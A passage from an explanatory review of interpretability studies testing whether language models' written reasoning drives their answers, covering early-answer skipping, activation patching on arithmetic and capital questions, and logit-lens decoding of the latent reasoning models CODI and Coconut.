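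Xu and colleagues ran a more practical test by skipping the reasoning. They let a model write five tokens of reasoning, then made it answer at once if their reader was already confident about the answer. With a strict threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of everyday-knowledge questions and on none of the counting problems. Average accuracy over all 12 tasks fell by just 0.03 points, but the model skipped its reasoning on only 2.8% of questions on average, so it lost about one point of accuracy on the questions where it skipped. With a looser threshold, the corresponding loss was about six points. A confident early reading is therefore a fairly good sign that the model can do without its reasoning, but it doesn't show that the reasoning has no influence when the model writes it.

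### An intervention that would settle it

Kudo and colleagues came closest to a decisive test. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on a problem with "B=2+4" but replaced the states at two tokens of the question, from layer 12 up, with those from a run on "B=2+3". The model then always gave the answer to the second problem. When they made the same replacement but forced the model to follow the written steps for the first problem, it always gave the answer to the first. The early value therefore influences the answer through the text, and the text overrides it when the two conflict.

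The experiment has two weaknesses. The replaced states may contain the changed digit as well as the calculated sum, in which case the model could have redone the calculation. The forced steps also end with the last addition written out, so the model only has to add the two digits immediately before the answer.

Zahedi and colleagues made no edits in their experiment on early answers, but they describe the missing test, which would swap the answer at the question's tokens and then let the model reason freely. For example, an experimenter could replace the early answer "Canberra" with "Ottawa" at the tokens of the Opera House question. If the model then argues for Ottawa, the early answer guides its reasoning. If it writes "Australia" but still answers "Ottawa", the early answer reaches the output without passing through the reasoning.

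The model might also answer "Canberra" as before. To interpret that result, the experimenter would repeat the swap and have the model answer immediately. If it now answers "Ottawa", the edit works, and the written reasoning must have restored the right answer. If it answers "Canberra" both times, either the edit is too weak or the model doesn't use the word at that position. Comparing with random edits of the same size would show whether any change comes from swapping the answer or from general damage.

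Timing could be a problem for this test. In the Dallas questions, replacing the whole hidden state at the city token has no effect from layer 25 onward, because later positions have already copied the information they use. "Canberra" becomes the top word at the question mark only at layer 25 or 27. If later tokens copy from the question mark at similar depths, the answer may appear there too late for them to use, and editing it at those layers would then have no effect either.

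### Lens readings of CODI

All these experiments rely on written reasoning for comparison, but some models don't produce any. The CODI training method makes a model reason in a fixed number of hidden vectors. The model's final hidden state passes through a small trained network and becomes the next input, in place of a written token's embedding. After six such vectors, a special marker prompts the model to answer in words.

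Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, first tested whether the hidden vectors matter. They took CODI and a related method, Coconut, on GPT-2 Small and a Llama model with one billion parameters, and stopped the reasoning after zero to five vectors. On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answer without any hidden reasoning. These models had done better than ones trained to answer directly, but the advantage nearly disappeared when the team trained a single model to answer both with and without hidden reasoning. On these tasks, it would therefore have been a mistake to treat even sensible decoded words as evidence of a thought process in the vectors.

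On school mathematics, by contrast, the Llama version of CODI answered 56.0% of problems correctly, compared with 30.1% for a model trained to answer directly and 59.4% for one that writes out its steps. The team decoded each hidden vector with the unembedding and kept the top ten tokens. An algorithm then worked backwards from the answer, checking whether the numbers in a known solution appeared in the right order. In one problem, a woman solves three crosswords at ten minutes each and eight sudokus at five minutes each. The top tokens from a Coconut model's vectors were 30, 40 and 70, in that order. Depending on the model and method, the algorithm found a complete solution for 65–93% of correctly answered problems.

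The algorithm found solutions less often for wrong answers, but part of this difference comes from the method itself. When the model answers correctly, the decoded tokens automatically include the last number of the solution, whereas for a wrong answer the algorithm has to find the right result among the lower-ranked tokens. To avoid depending on a known solution, Dilgren and Wiegreffe also generated candidate steps from the decoded tokens, changed numbers in the prompt and checked whether the decoded tokens changed accordingly. This test confirmed a sequence of steps for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

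Such a match shows that the readings follow the numbers in the problem, but doesn't prove that the model calculates with them. In CODI, the lens also decodes the hidden state before the small network transforms it, so a number readable there may be missing from the vector the model receives. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) therefore combines the logit lens with probes, attention analysis and patching to trace how CODI forms, stores and uses intermediate values in problems with several sequential steps.

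CODI is also an unusually easy case for the logit lens. It learns from written solutions, and its training pulls a key hidden state towards that of a model that writes out its steps. This may be why its vectors decode into the numbers a person would write down. A model that learned to reason in hidden vectors without written examples would not be trained to keep them close to words in this way, so the logit lens's success on CODI is weak evidence that it would work on such a model.
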